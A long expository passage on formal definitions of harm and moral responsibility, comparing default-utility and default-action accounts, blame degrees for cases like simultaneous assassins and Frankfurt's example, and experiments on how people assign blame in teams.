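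An act that leaves someone below the default harms him only if an alternative would have been better for him. Surgery that can give a patient only temporary relief leaves him below the default of good health even when it succeeds. It does not harm him, because no alternative would have been better.

### The car that hit the fence

An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it within 8 seconds. The system's standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to react to an alert, which is too long, so the car drives into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him much more severely. Beckers and colleagues assign utilities of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to the injury from the fence and 0 to the worse crash.

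Suppose first that the default is 1. Bob's utility of 0.5 is below it, so the first condition holds. For the second, we hold fixed the fact that he did not hit the stationary car and suppose that the system did nothing. He would then hit neither the car nor the fence, and his utility would be 1, so the system harmed him. The harm was not strict, because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash, and the manufacturer can argue that avoiding that crash justified the harm.

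Now suppose the default is 0.5, perhaps because a minor injury is the best anyone can expect in that situation. Bob's utility is no longer below the default, so the system did not harm him.

Bob claims that he could have swerved around the stationary car if the system had alerted him. This adds a third option to the model.

| Options open to the system | Default 1 | Default 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing or hit the fence | Harm, but not strict harm | No harm |
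| Do nothing, hit the fence or alert Bob | Strict harm | No harm |

With a default of 0.5, Bob's driving skill makes no difference, because the first condition does not depend on the alternatives. For his skill to matter, he must first justify a different default.

The verdict in the upper left cell is debatable. It relies on a situation in which the system does nothing and Bob still misses a car directly in front of him. The philosophers Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg discuss essentially the same case and conclude that there is no harm.

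### Euthanasia and the missed tumour

People disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default. Suppose death has a utility of 0.2 for the patient, and better pain relief would have given him a life worth 0.4. On their definition, the doctor harmed him if the default is 0.4 or above, but not if it is 0.2. If the only alternative was a life of pain worth 0.1, the second condition fails and there is no harm under any default. Anyone who still objects to euthanasia in that case must disagree about the patient's utilities or think it wrong for a reason other than harm.

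The other dispute concerns an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors but overlooks one patient's operable tumour. He dies without surgery, though he would probably have lived if a doctor had read the scan. His family can take survival as the default, in which case the system harmed him by failing to recommend surgery. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so one should compare his death only with outcomes that were possible under that policy.

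Beckers and colleagues model the hospital's reply as a lower default. The reply could equally be a claim about the alternatives, like the manufacturer's claim that the car could only hit the fence or do nothing. The definition identifies what the parties disagree about but gives a court no reason to side with either. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default and regard this flexibility as an advantage.

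### How much harm?

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which they expanded in 2026, the three authors measure the amount of harm. For each alternative that satisfies the second condition, the harm is:

the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower − the utility of the actual outcome

A negative result counts as 0, and if there are several alternatives, the largest result counts. With a default of 1, the car harmed Bob by 0.5.

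Minimizing harm differs from maximizing utility because utility above the default does not affect the amount of harm. Suppose a waiter expects a tip of $20, and each dollar is worth 0.01 to him. If Alice has $30, she maximizes his utility by giving him all of it, but any tip of $20 or more does him no harm. If she has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.04, since $5 was the most she could have given.

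When the outcome is uncertain, one can weight each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery has a 0.9 chance of curing him completely and a 0.1 chance of killing him.

| Measure | Medication | Surgery | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.9 | Surgery |
| Expected harm, default 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Surgery |
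| Expected harm, default 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | Medication |

In the middle row, *Quantifying Harm* prints 0.5 and 0.1, which do not follow from the formula but give the same ranking. The default of 0.5 suits a patient who has become used to the medication. Beckers and colleagues like the result because it avoids risking an outcome that is good enough. But medication would still rank above surgery if surgery killed only one patient in a million, because the formula ignores any gain above the default. They define benefit separately, with a default that may be higher than the one for harm, but do not say how to weigh benefits against harms.

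Beckers and colleagues also allow a function that adjusts the probabilities before calculating expected harm. Suppose driving at 80 percent of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of death. If the loss assigned to death is large enough, both expected utility and expected harm favour driving slowly, yet most people drive at the limit. Treating the risk as zero reproduces their preference. People overweight other small risks, such as terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Such adjustments may describe how people think, but a car manufacturer that treated fatal crashes as impossible would be making a mistake in measuring harm. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers must consider which weights are justified as well as which ones people use.

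To measure the harm to a population, they add up the harm to each person, then add a penalty if the average harm to a group identified in advance exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. A policy that harms a thousand people from one poor minority can therefore count as worse than one that harms a thousand people at random.

One of their examples of adding up harm does not work as they intend. A hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. They take everyone's current state of health as the default and conclude that killing Billy harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody. But the five patients are alive now and will die if the hospital spares Billy. If their default is being alive, however ill, sparing him harms all five. Avoiding this result requires setting the patients' default as low as death, and then even shooting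 one of them would not harm him. The group penalty might protect Billy, but it could also apply to the five patients, since they are a small group too.

### Comparing with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the comparative account but choose a default *action* instead of a default utility. The harm is how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action, or 0 if the person would have been no better off. If it is uncertain what would have happened, they average the harm over the possibilities, given what did happen.

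Richens and colleagues begin with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Both have a survival rate of 80 percent, but they report that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
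| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Harmed, by Richens and colleagues' definition | 0% | 10% |
| Harmed, by Beckers and colleagues' definition | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues use "no treatment" as the default action. By that standard, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it, while treatment 2 harms the half of those it kills who would have lived untreated. Beckers and colleagues use being cured as the default utility and compare all the options. They count as harmed everyone killed by treatment 2, and also the patients who die after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2, who make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the total.

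These percentages assume that a patient's reactions to the different options are independent. If everyone allergic to treatment 2 would have died untreated, the treatment harms nobody by Richens and colleagues' definition. If all of them would have recovered untreated, it harms 20 percent of patients. A trial would show the same survival rates in both cases, because no patient can be both treated and untreated.

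### What expected-utility maximizers cannot do

Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility exceeds that of the default action by its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This difference is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. To make the agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract the expected harm again, multiplied by a number they call *harm aversion*.

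They call an action strictly harmful if another action would have had at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. They also prove a stronger claim, under fairly weak conditions, about objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. For every such objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an agent that maximizes the objective can choose a strictly harmful action, even if it retrains after the change. To remedy this, they propose a causal model that lets the agent calculate what would have happened otherwise.

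The result is weaker than it sounds for an agent that maximizes the user's own expected utility. Such an agent never passes over an action with higher expected utility, so its choice can be strictly harmful only if another action has the same expected utility. The theorem is stronger for other objectives, such as rewards learned from human feedback, because these can favour actions that are both less useful and more harmful. But it proves that a damaging change exists without showing that one is likely.

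Their practical example is the drug aripiprazole. They used a model, based on a meta-analysis of randomized trials, that predicts how much each daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The default action was a dose of zero, so harm meant that a patient's symptoms would have improved more without the drug. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day if they ignored harm and 17.3 mg with a harm aversion of 100. Near the best dose, a small loss of effect bought a large reduction in harm:

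| Loss of expected effect | Reduction in expected harm |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 2% | 90% |

Penalizing doses with more variable results also led to lower doses in this model. Richens and colleagues then changed the model so that untreated patients' results varied more and higher doses reduced the variation. Penalizing variability now led to a dose that was less effective and more harmful than the one with the greatest expected effect.

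Utility here is only the reduction in symptoms, so the measure leaves out other side effects. The 90 percent figure also depends on the model's assumptions about how a treated patient would have done without the drug, which the trials could not observe.

### What each side says against the other

Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, taking the default action never counts as harm. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and her patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the definition implies that she did not harm him. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is a baseline for comparison, not a moral standard, and that the natural comparison here is with no treatment. They compare a doctor's neglect of a patient with the treatment the doctor should have given, but a passing stranger's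 conduct with doing nothing. These choices are sensible, but they depend on what each person ought to do, much as the default utility depends on what Robin or the waiter is entitled to expect.

Beckers and colleagues also point out that if no treatment is the default, leaving everyone untreated harms no one, so minimizing harm favours it over treatment 2. Richens and colleagues, however, weigh harm against benefit. With a harm aversion of *h*, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1*h* and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 is better as long as *h* is below 3. An agent with the harm aversion of 100 used in the dosing example would leave patients untreated, even though treatment 2 raises their chance of survival from 50 to 80 percent.

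Preemption is harder for Richens and colleagues, because their basic definition uses but-for causation. They solve this by following only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome. If Alice steals $1 from Bob before Eve can steal $2, they ignore Alice's effect on Eve and conclude that Alice harmed him. If Alice painlessly shoots Bob before Eve can torture him to death, they include that effect and conclude that Alice did not harm him. The equations are the same in both cases. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose the paths can tailor the result.

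Richens and colleagues think that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary but not sufficient for harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will fire if the soldier's officer attempts a rescue, and the other will fire if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way. The requirement for strict harm does not avoid this result, since a rescue attempt would not have made the outcome worse.

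Another objection concerns the default utility. Alice keeps her golf club instead of giving it to Bob, and Eve robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding the club. Eve harmed Bob, so the default must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then the definition implies that Alice harmed him too, because he would have been better off if she had given him the club. A low default gave the right verdict about Robin's clubs, but here it would imply that Eve did not harm Bob. The objection is serious because the situation has a single default utility, whereas Bob can expect different things of Alice and Eve. A default action can be different for each of them.

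### Philosophers, statisticians and later uses

Philosophers have continued to revise the comparative account. Immerman defends a version designed to solve the preemption problem in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. For cases like Robin's, Justin Klocksiem distinguishes between there being harm and an agent's having *done* harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this approach in *Doing Harm*. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* attributes the failures to judging every act by the same criterion, and proposes giving priority to the alternatives that are relevant in the situation. Its verdicts then depend largely on which alternatives count as relevant, as with Bob's third option.

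Statisticians disagree about whether doctors should use counterfactual harm. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual rule of treating patients if treatment improves the average outcome. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl would also consider how many patients the treatment kills who would otherwise have recovered. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast the counterfactual definition of harm with definitions that use only quantities an experiment can identify, and show that the choice affects decisions in practice.

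*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) adds that comparing several treatments in pairs can produce a cycle, and illustrates this with tuberculosis. In a simpler invented case, there are three equally common types of patient, for whom the treatments rank from best to worst as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of patients do better on A than on B, two-thirds on B than on C, and two-thirds on C than on A. Whichever treatment a doctor chooses, most patients would have done better on one of the others. Richens and colleagues' rule avoids the cycle if it uses the same default action for all the treatments, since each treatment then gets a single score.

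Work on AI safety has used both kinds of default. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) restates the definition with a default utility for use in safety specifications. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) cites Beckers and colleagues for the causal account of harm, but its own formula has no default utility. For situations in which a baseline decision turned out well, the formula calculates the expected result of a different decision, using the AI system's internal model of the world. This is closer to Richens and colleagues' comparison with a default action.

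## Cases on which the definitions disagree

If two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither assassin left him worse off than he would otherwise have been. The simple comparative account of harm therefore implies that neither harmed him. Definitions of responsibility also disagree about this case, because some require that the agent could have made a difference to the outcome, while others require only that he contributed to it.

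### Two assassins who fire at once

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* takes this case from Braham and van Hees and calls each assassin "clearly responsible". The table gives the results for each assassin in two versions, one where each is certain that the other will shoot and one where each thinks the chance is only 0.9. In either version, both assassins shoot, and neither would have lost anything by holding fire.

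| Measure | Each certain of the other | Each gives the other a 0.9 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of blame | 1/2 | 0.55 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 0 | 0.1 |
| The pair's degree of blameworthiness | 1 | 1 |
| Each assassin's Shapley share, by his own beliefs | 1/2 | 0.55 |
| Braham and van Hees | Responsible | Responsible |
| Beckers | Responsible, degree α | Responsible, degree 0.1 + α |
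| Counterfactual responsibility | Not responsible | Not responsible |

Each shot's degree of responsibility is 1/2 because the two shots together form a cause and each is half of it. Under the earlier definition of cause, which Halpern still used in his 2014 review, each shot would be a cause by itself. Its degree would still be 1/2, since one change (the other man not shooting) would make it decisive.

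An assassin who is certain that his partner will shoot has a degree of blameworthiness of 0, like the marksmen in Beckers's firing squad. The pair has a degree of 1 if they could have agreed at no cost not to shoot. If they could not communicate, the pair's degree would also be close to 0, and nobody would be blameworthy for the murder, either individually or as a group.

Counterfactual responsibility is the same in both columns because it does not depend on beliefs. Neither man could have guaranteed the victim's survival. Braham and van Hees hold each man responsible because his shot was sufficient for the death and he could have avoided contributing to it. Beckers also holds the assassins responsible when they are certain, as he does the firing squad. He cites a similar case from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which someone knows that an outcome will follow whatever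 he does and is still responsible because he chooses to cause it.

When each assassin thinks the other has a 0.9 chance of shooting, the degree of blame is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The Shapley share is also 0.55. By his own beliefs, an assassin adds 0.1 to the victim's chance of survival if he is the first to hold fire and 1 if he is the second, and his share is the average of the two. The degree of blame and the Shapley share agree for any probability and any number of shooters, provided that holding fire and coordinating are free. Whoever the actual shooters are, the victim would have survived only if all of them had held fire, so the Shapley value divides the blame equally among them. Each shooter's degree of responsibility is the same equal share. In such cases, Chockler and Halpern's measure does help to divide a group's blame, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had suggested it might.

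Suppose an assassin is paid a fee to shoot a victim and is certain that his partner will kill the victim anyway. If he were guaranteed the fee without shooting, he would stay at home, since the victim would die without his help. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, he therefore intends only to earn the fee, even if he also wants the victim dead. His shot is part of a cause of the death, but he is not blameworthy for the death and did not intend it. He does meet Ashton's definition of oblique intent, because he knows that the death is certain.

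### Frankfurt's case

Under the principle of alternative possibilities, a person is responsible for an act only if he could have acted differently. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of Harry Frankfurt's counterexample, Jones poisons Smith's drink and Smith dies. Another man, Black, was secretly watching Jones, and would have given him a gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith if he had not used the poison. Jones seems as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there, although Smith would have died even if Jones had not poisoned him.

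In most versions, Black would have made Jones perform the same action. The philosophers David Widerker, Carl Ginet and Robert Kane replied to these versions with a dilemma. Black has to rely on some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, the decision was already determined, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise.

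Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set determinism aside and assume that agents have choices. In their version, Jones could have acted otherwise by leaving the drink alone, but he could not have saved Smith. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, Peter van Inwagen (2025) defends alternative possibilities, arguing that a person is responsible for what he has done only if on some occasion he was able to act otherwise. This condition allows us to hold Jones responsible. Counterfactual responsibility is stricter and excuses him, because it requires an action that would have prevented the death.

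The other definitions give different answers depending on what Jones knew.

| Measure, for Jones | Unaware of Black | Certain that Black would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley share of the blame | 1 | 1/2, with 1/2 for Black |
| Braham and van Hees | Responsible | Responsible |
| Beckers | Responsible, degree 1 + α | Responsible, degree α |
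| Counterfactual responsibility | Not responsible | Not responsible |

The poisoning is a cause for the same reason that Suzy's throw is a cause when Billy is standing ready. If we hold fixed that Black did not persuade Jones to shoot, Smith would have lived without the poison. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 under the later rule, which counts the variable held fixed, and 1 under the original rule.

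Braham and van Hees present Frankfurt's example as a case their theory can handle. Their verdict on Jones is right, but Beckers disputes that the theory handles the case, because it treats strategies as causes and so counts Black as a cause too, even though he did nothing. Braham and van Hees had replied that only Jones's responsibility was at issue, which Beckers considers no defence.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Jones intended the death. This is easy to show if he knew nothing of Black, because he would have had no reason to poison Smith if Smith had been going to die anyway. If Jones was certain about Black, the answer depends on how he felt about shooting. If he found it no worse than poisoning, leaving the drink alone would have suited him just as well, and their definition implies that he intended nothing by the poisoning. If he preferred poison, he intended both to have Smith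 dead and to avoid using the gun.

Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 1 minus the probability that Smith would have died anyway. It is 1 if Jones had no idea that Black was there, 0.1 if he gave Black a 0.9 chance of succeeding, and 0 if he was certain Black would succeed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore agree with the common intuition that Jones is to blame in the usual case, where Black is hidden and nobody could have expected Jones to know about him.

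They defend the 0 with an election example in which Jones votes for a candidate whom the army will install even if he loses. If the army is certain to succeed, they think it reasonable that Jones is not blameworthy for the result. They add that nobody could reasonably be certain of this, so his degree of blameworthiness should be low but above 0.

The election makes the 0 look more acceptable than it is, because voting for someone is not normally wrong. If Jones instead forged thousands of ballots, we would blame him for the fraud, but perhaps not for the candidate's being in power, since the army would have put the candidate there anyway. This distinction gives Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner a better defence than the one they offered. Jones the poisoner has a degree of 0 for *Smith dies*, but a degree of 1 for *Smith dies of poison*, because Smith would not have died of poison if Jones had left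 the drink alone. Philosophers already distinguish these two kinds of outcome. *The Inevitable* discusses Robert Heinaman's account of responsibility for "consequence-universals", which are general results, such as Smith's being dead, rather than the particular death that occurred.

Describing outcomes more finely creates a problem, though. Suppose Jones knows that Black's plan would give Smith a slow and painful death, and gives Smith a painless poison to spare him that. Jones is still blameworthy to degree 1 for *Smith dies of poison*. Excusing him would require comparing the death he caused with the one he prevented, which the formula does not do.

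The point about certainty is weaker. If Jones gives Black a 0.99 chance of succeeding, Jones's degree of blame is 0.01. It is hard to believe that noticing someone else who would have arranged the murder makes him nearly blameless for it, when he wanted to commit it. Now suppose Jones is certain that he will poison Smith and hires Black himself as a backup. Hiring Black does not raise the risk to Smith, since Jones expects to kill him anyway, and with Black in place the poisoning does not raise it either, so each act has a degree of 0. We get the degree of 1 that Jones deserves only if we treat the two acts as a single plan and compare it with doing neither. Friedenberg and Halpern applied the same remedy to groups, but here it is applied to two acts by one man.

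### The same attempt with and without a death

Suppose that two gunmen, each working alone, fire at different people. Each believes that he has a 0.8 chance of killing his target, who will certainly live if he does not fire. One kills his target, but the other misses because his target bends down to tie a shoelace. Philosophers call it moral luck when something outside a person's control affects how we should judge him morally.

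| Measure | The gunman who kills | The gunman who misses |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of blame | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Intends the death | Yes | Yes |
| Braham and van Hees | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Beckers | Responsible, degree 0.8 + 0.8α | Not responsible |
| Counterfactual responsibility | Responsible | Not responsible |

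The shoelace makes no difference to measures based only on what each man believed and wanted, but it decides the answer for measures that require a death. It also makes no difference to Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame if that is calculated from beliefs held before the shot. If it is calculated from beliefs held afterwards, one man's degree of blame is 1 and the other's is 0.

Another of Beckers's examples depends on a smaller piece of luck. Two assassins fire, but one is slightly faster. His bullet kills the victim, who collapses and so avoids the second bullet. Beckers concludes that the slower assassin is not responsible for the death, but that his act is still blameworthy. Braham and van Hees similarly separate holding someone accountable for an outcome from judging his character and aims. Both accounts therefore imply that the assassin who missed is not responsible for a death,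 but neither implies that he is a better man than the one who killed.

Blameworthiness can also depend on luck. Suppose two assassins have the same motives and receive the same fee. One believes that he is working alone, so his degree of blameworthiness is 1. The other happens to hear that a second man is certain to shoot, so his degree is 0, although he has done nothing to deserve the lower figure. Beckers describes a reliable assassin and a partner who almost never shoots, but both shoot on this occasion. If their chances of shooting are 0.9 and 0.1, and each judges the other correctly, the reliable man has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.9 and the hesitant man 0.1. The reliable man is more to blame only because he could not count on his partner. Beckers's own degrees, 0.9 + α and 0.1 + α, preserve this difference, which he regards as correct.

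Braham and van Hees's definition gives the same answer for both members of that pair and for the assassins with and without a colleague. A measure that excludes all luck would have to ignore both the shoelace and the colleague. The agent's intention comes closest, but the example of the man with the fee showed that even an agent's intention can change once he knows that someone else will shoot.

### Choosing, punishing and compensating

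Some of these answers conflict only because they serve different purposes. Braham and van Hees say they are concerned with holding people accountable for what has already happened, and set aside obligations about future outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness, by contrast, is forward-looking. One can therefore accept both that an assassin's shot would not change the victim's chances of survival and that, after the murder, he is one of the people responsible.

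For compensation, the shares have to add up to the victim's loss. A degree of 0 for each assassin would leave the family with nothing, and finding both responsible does not settle how much each should finally pay. The natural answer is that each pays half, and this should not depend on what either man believed about the other. If each man's share were based on his own beliefs, the two shares of 0.55 would add up to 110 percent of the loss. Friedenberg and Halpern add that courts may consider how far each person departed from the legal norm, a factor their measure leaves out.

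Frankfurt's case shows that one should decide who contributed to a harm before dividing blame or damages. If Jones was certain that Black would intervene if he didn't act, the Shapley value assigns half the blame to each of them. Yet Jones poisoned Smith without any help, so he should pay all the damages. The causal definitions are better for deciding who should pay, and the Shapley value is better for dividing the damages among those people.

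The dispute about the shoelace also narrows to whether luck should affect punishment. Someone deciding whether to fire can consider how likely he is to hit, but not whether he will be lucky. Afterwards, the gunman who missed owes no compensation for a death, because nobody died. For punishment, one can argue that the two gunmen deserve the same sentence because they made the same choice, or that only one of them should be punished for a death. The definitions make both positions precise but give no reason to prefer either.

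Stating the purpose does not settle whether the assassin who is certain that his partner will kill the victim ought to hold fire. If only the risk to the victim matters, he has no reason to, and a fee of one dollar would be enough to justify shooting. For Beckers, and for Braham and van Hees, he does have a reason, because he can avoid being one of the killers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could give him a reason only by adding an outcome such as *the victim dies from my bullet* and treating it as bad in itself.

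This disagreement about the choice also affects punishment. Van Inwagen proposes the principle that if something is a person's fault, there is something he should have done and did not do. If the victim's death is the assassin's fault, the obvious thing he should have done is hold fire. A court that convicts both men for the death therefore has to accept that each ought to have held fire, even though his doing so would not have saved the victim. So a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for the death cannot be a complete assessment of either man's choice before he made it.

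Most people would accept this conclusion about assassins, but it is less obvious in everyday cases. Braham and van Hees discuss someone who drives a large car for pleasure. The drive adds a little carbon dioxide to emissions that will change the climate with or without it. They cite two philosophers, Baylor Johnson and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who deny that such drivers are responsible for global warming. If that is right, Braham and van Hees argue, campaigns to change drivers' attitudes place undeserved moral burdens on them, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. Like the assassin, the driver contributes to a harm he cannot prevent, and he could easily have chosen not to contribute. If we hold the assassin responsible but not the driver, we must be relying on some other difference between them, perhaps that the assassin wants his victim dead or that there are only two killers.

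## Whether people judge as the definitions say

Most of the verdicts on assassins, marksmen and fishermen rest on what a few philosophers and computer scientists find plausible, and other people may judge differently. Friedenberg and Halpern considered whether their definitions describe how people assign blame or prescribe how they should, and answered "both". To test the descriptive claim, they planned experiments on whether people blame a group less when coordinating seems harder, and blame a member more when she could have contributed more. They thought legal penalties might also serve as a rough measure of blame. They suggested that the definitions might still guide judgments about self-driving cars even if people judge somewhat differently.

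Experiments directly test whether a definition describes how people judge, but they are evidence about how people should judge only if people's judgments about simple cases are mostly sound. Halpern and his critics assume this whenever they reject a definition for giving the wrong answer about Suzy and Billy, so they can't simply dismiss a survey in which most people disagree with them.

Legal findings are harder to use as evidence. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes an inquest into the death of a barrister who aimed a shotgun at police during a siege in London. Three marksmen shot him, and any one of the wounds could have killed him. The 1/(k+1) rule gives each marksman a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the death, and gives the barrister a degree of 1 because nobody would have fired if he had not aimed his gun. The inquest found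 the shots lawful because the marksmen had used reasonable force to defend themselves or others. That finding is about justification, so it is not evidence for or against the figure of 1/3.

### Counting triangles

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, ran the first experimental test of the 1/(k+1) rule. Sixty-nine people each played a counting game with three computer players. In each of ten rounds, they had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. They then saw how far off each answer was and rated, from 0 to 10, how responsible each player, including themselves, was for the group's win or loss. For some participants, the group won if the four errors added up to no more than 6. For others, it won only if every error was 2 or less, and for the rest, it won if at least one player had the exact answer.

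The table shows what three accounts predict for a loss in the second version of the game, where John and Toby both exceeded the limit.

| Player | Error | Responsibility matches error | But-for test | 1/(k+1) rule, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Toby | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mark | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kathy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gerstenberg and Lagnado correlated each account's predictions with each participant's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The median correlation was 0.61 for the 1/(k+1) rule, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching the error. The 1/(k+1) rule gave the best fit for 52 participants, the but-for test for none, and matching the error for the other 17.

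This is clearly better than two simple rivals, but a correlation of 0.61 leaves well over half of the variation in a person's ratings unexplained. This is partly because participants cared about the size of an error even when it didn't affect the result. They blamed a player who was off by 4 more than one who was off by 3, though both had exceeded the limit of 2.

### Teams whose members have different jobs

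All four players in the triangle game had the same job, so participants might simply have divided the blame among everyone who failed, or decided that a task several players failed must be hard. To rule out these explanations, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (*Finding fault*, 2012) used teams whose members had different jobs.

In their first experiment, 83 students in Jerusalem read about four chefs on a television show. A and B each made a starter, C made the main course and D made the dessert. The team won if the main course, the dessert and at least one starter were good. In the second experiment, 61 students in London judged teams with the same structure in a computer game. In every case, A failed and the team lost. The table shows how much participants blamed A, on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 0 to 10 in the second.

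| Who succeeded | 1/(k+1) rule | Equal shares among those who failed | Blame, first experiment | Blame, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| Only B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| Only C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | 1/2 | – | 6.95 |

When B made a good starter, participants blamed A less, although fewer people were left to share the blame. Dividing the blame equally among those who failed cannot explain this, but the 1/(k+1) rule can, because B's success made A's starter less important. The rule did less well when only C succeeded. It predicts that A will be blamed more in that case than when everyone failed, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant in either experiment.

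The second row also fits poorly with the version of the measure based on Halpern's 2015 definition of cause. The team would have won if C and D had succeeded, whatever A did, so A's failure is not part of any cause of the loss and his degree of responsibility is 0. Participants still gave him nearly 4 out of 10. Perhaps they were partly rating his own failure, though the question in the second experiment was about the team's loss.

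When everyone failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, whereas the rule gives all four a degree of 1/3. Zultan and colleagues explain this by the number of ways in which each person could have become decisive. A becomes decisive only if C and D both succeed. C becomes decisive if D succeeds and either A or B does, which gives two ways. They therefore replaced k, the smallest number of changes, with a number that also falls as the number of ways increases:

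k = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

Here n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of changes each way requires. For C this gives 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, so C's degree rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while A's stays at 1/3.

They tested the new formula on 40 Americans, using another team that could win only if D succeeded and either C or both A and B also succeeded. The table shows the results when every team member failed, and Shapley shares calculated by assuming that the whole team could have won for certain at no extra cost.

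| Player | 1/(k+1) rule | Rule that counts every way | Shapley share | Mean blame, from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 13.00 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 13.35 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 15.35 |
| D | 1/2 | 3/5 | 7/12 | 19.25 |

Participants blamed D more than C, as the new formula predicts and the old one does not. But when B succeeded, blame for C fell from 15.35 to 11.87, which fits neither formula because C still needed exactly one change to become decisive.

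The Shapley value also puts the players in the right order, both here and in the team of chefs. This partly supports Friedenberg and Halpern's expectation that people consider how much each member could have contributed. But their axiom of efficiency, which requires the shares to add up to the group's blame, does not describe what participants did. The four ratings add up to 61, three times the top of the scale. Participants were free to rate each player separately, so the result might be different if they had to divide a fine. Still, the ratings suggest that people don't think of blame as a fixed quantity, where more for one person means less for another.

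### How much the team needed him

Suppose a mugger attacks someone in front of a single bystander, who could have stopped the attack but does nothing. In another street, five bystanders do nothing during an attack that any one of them could have stopped. Each of the six could have changed the outcome, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Yet many people would hold the lone bystander more responsible, because nobody else was there to step in. He had greater *criticality*, which is Lagnado and colleagues' term for how important a person seems for the outcome before anyone acts.

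In one experiment, 40 online participants rated how critical a player was to various teams and then, after seeing the results, how responsible he was. They rated a player as highly critical if the team could not win without him, and as less critical the more team-mates could take his place. Criticality affected their responsibility ratings so much that it sometimes reversed the order given by the 1/(k+1) rule. When four players all fail, the rule gives each a degree of responsibility of 1 if one success would have been enough, and only 1/4 if all four had to succeed. But participants held a player more responsible in the second case.

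People still held a player more responsible the closer he was to being decisive. When the team structure stayed the same, the mean rating was 58 if one other result had to change to make the player decisive and 48 if two did. In two cases where he was already decisive, the mean ratings were 82 and 90. The next table shows how well each account, alone or in combination, correlated with the responsibility ratings.

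| Account | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Player's chance of being decisive, before anyone acts | 0.59 |
| Criticality (1 if indispensable, otherwise shared among substitutes) | 0.67 |
| But-for test | 0.74 |
| 1/(k+1) rule | 0.77 |
| But-for test and criticality | 0.89 |
| 1/(k+1) rule and criticality | 0.90 |

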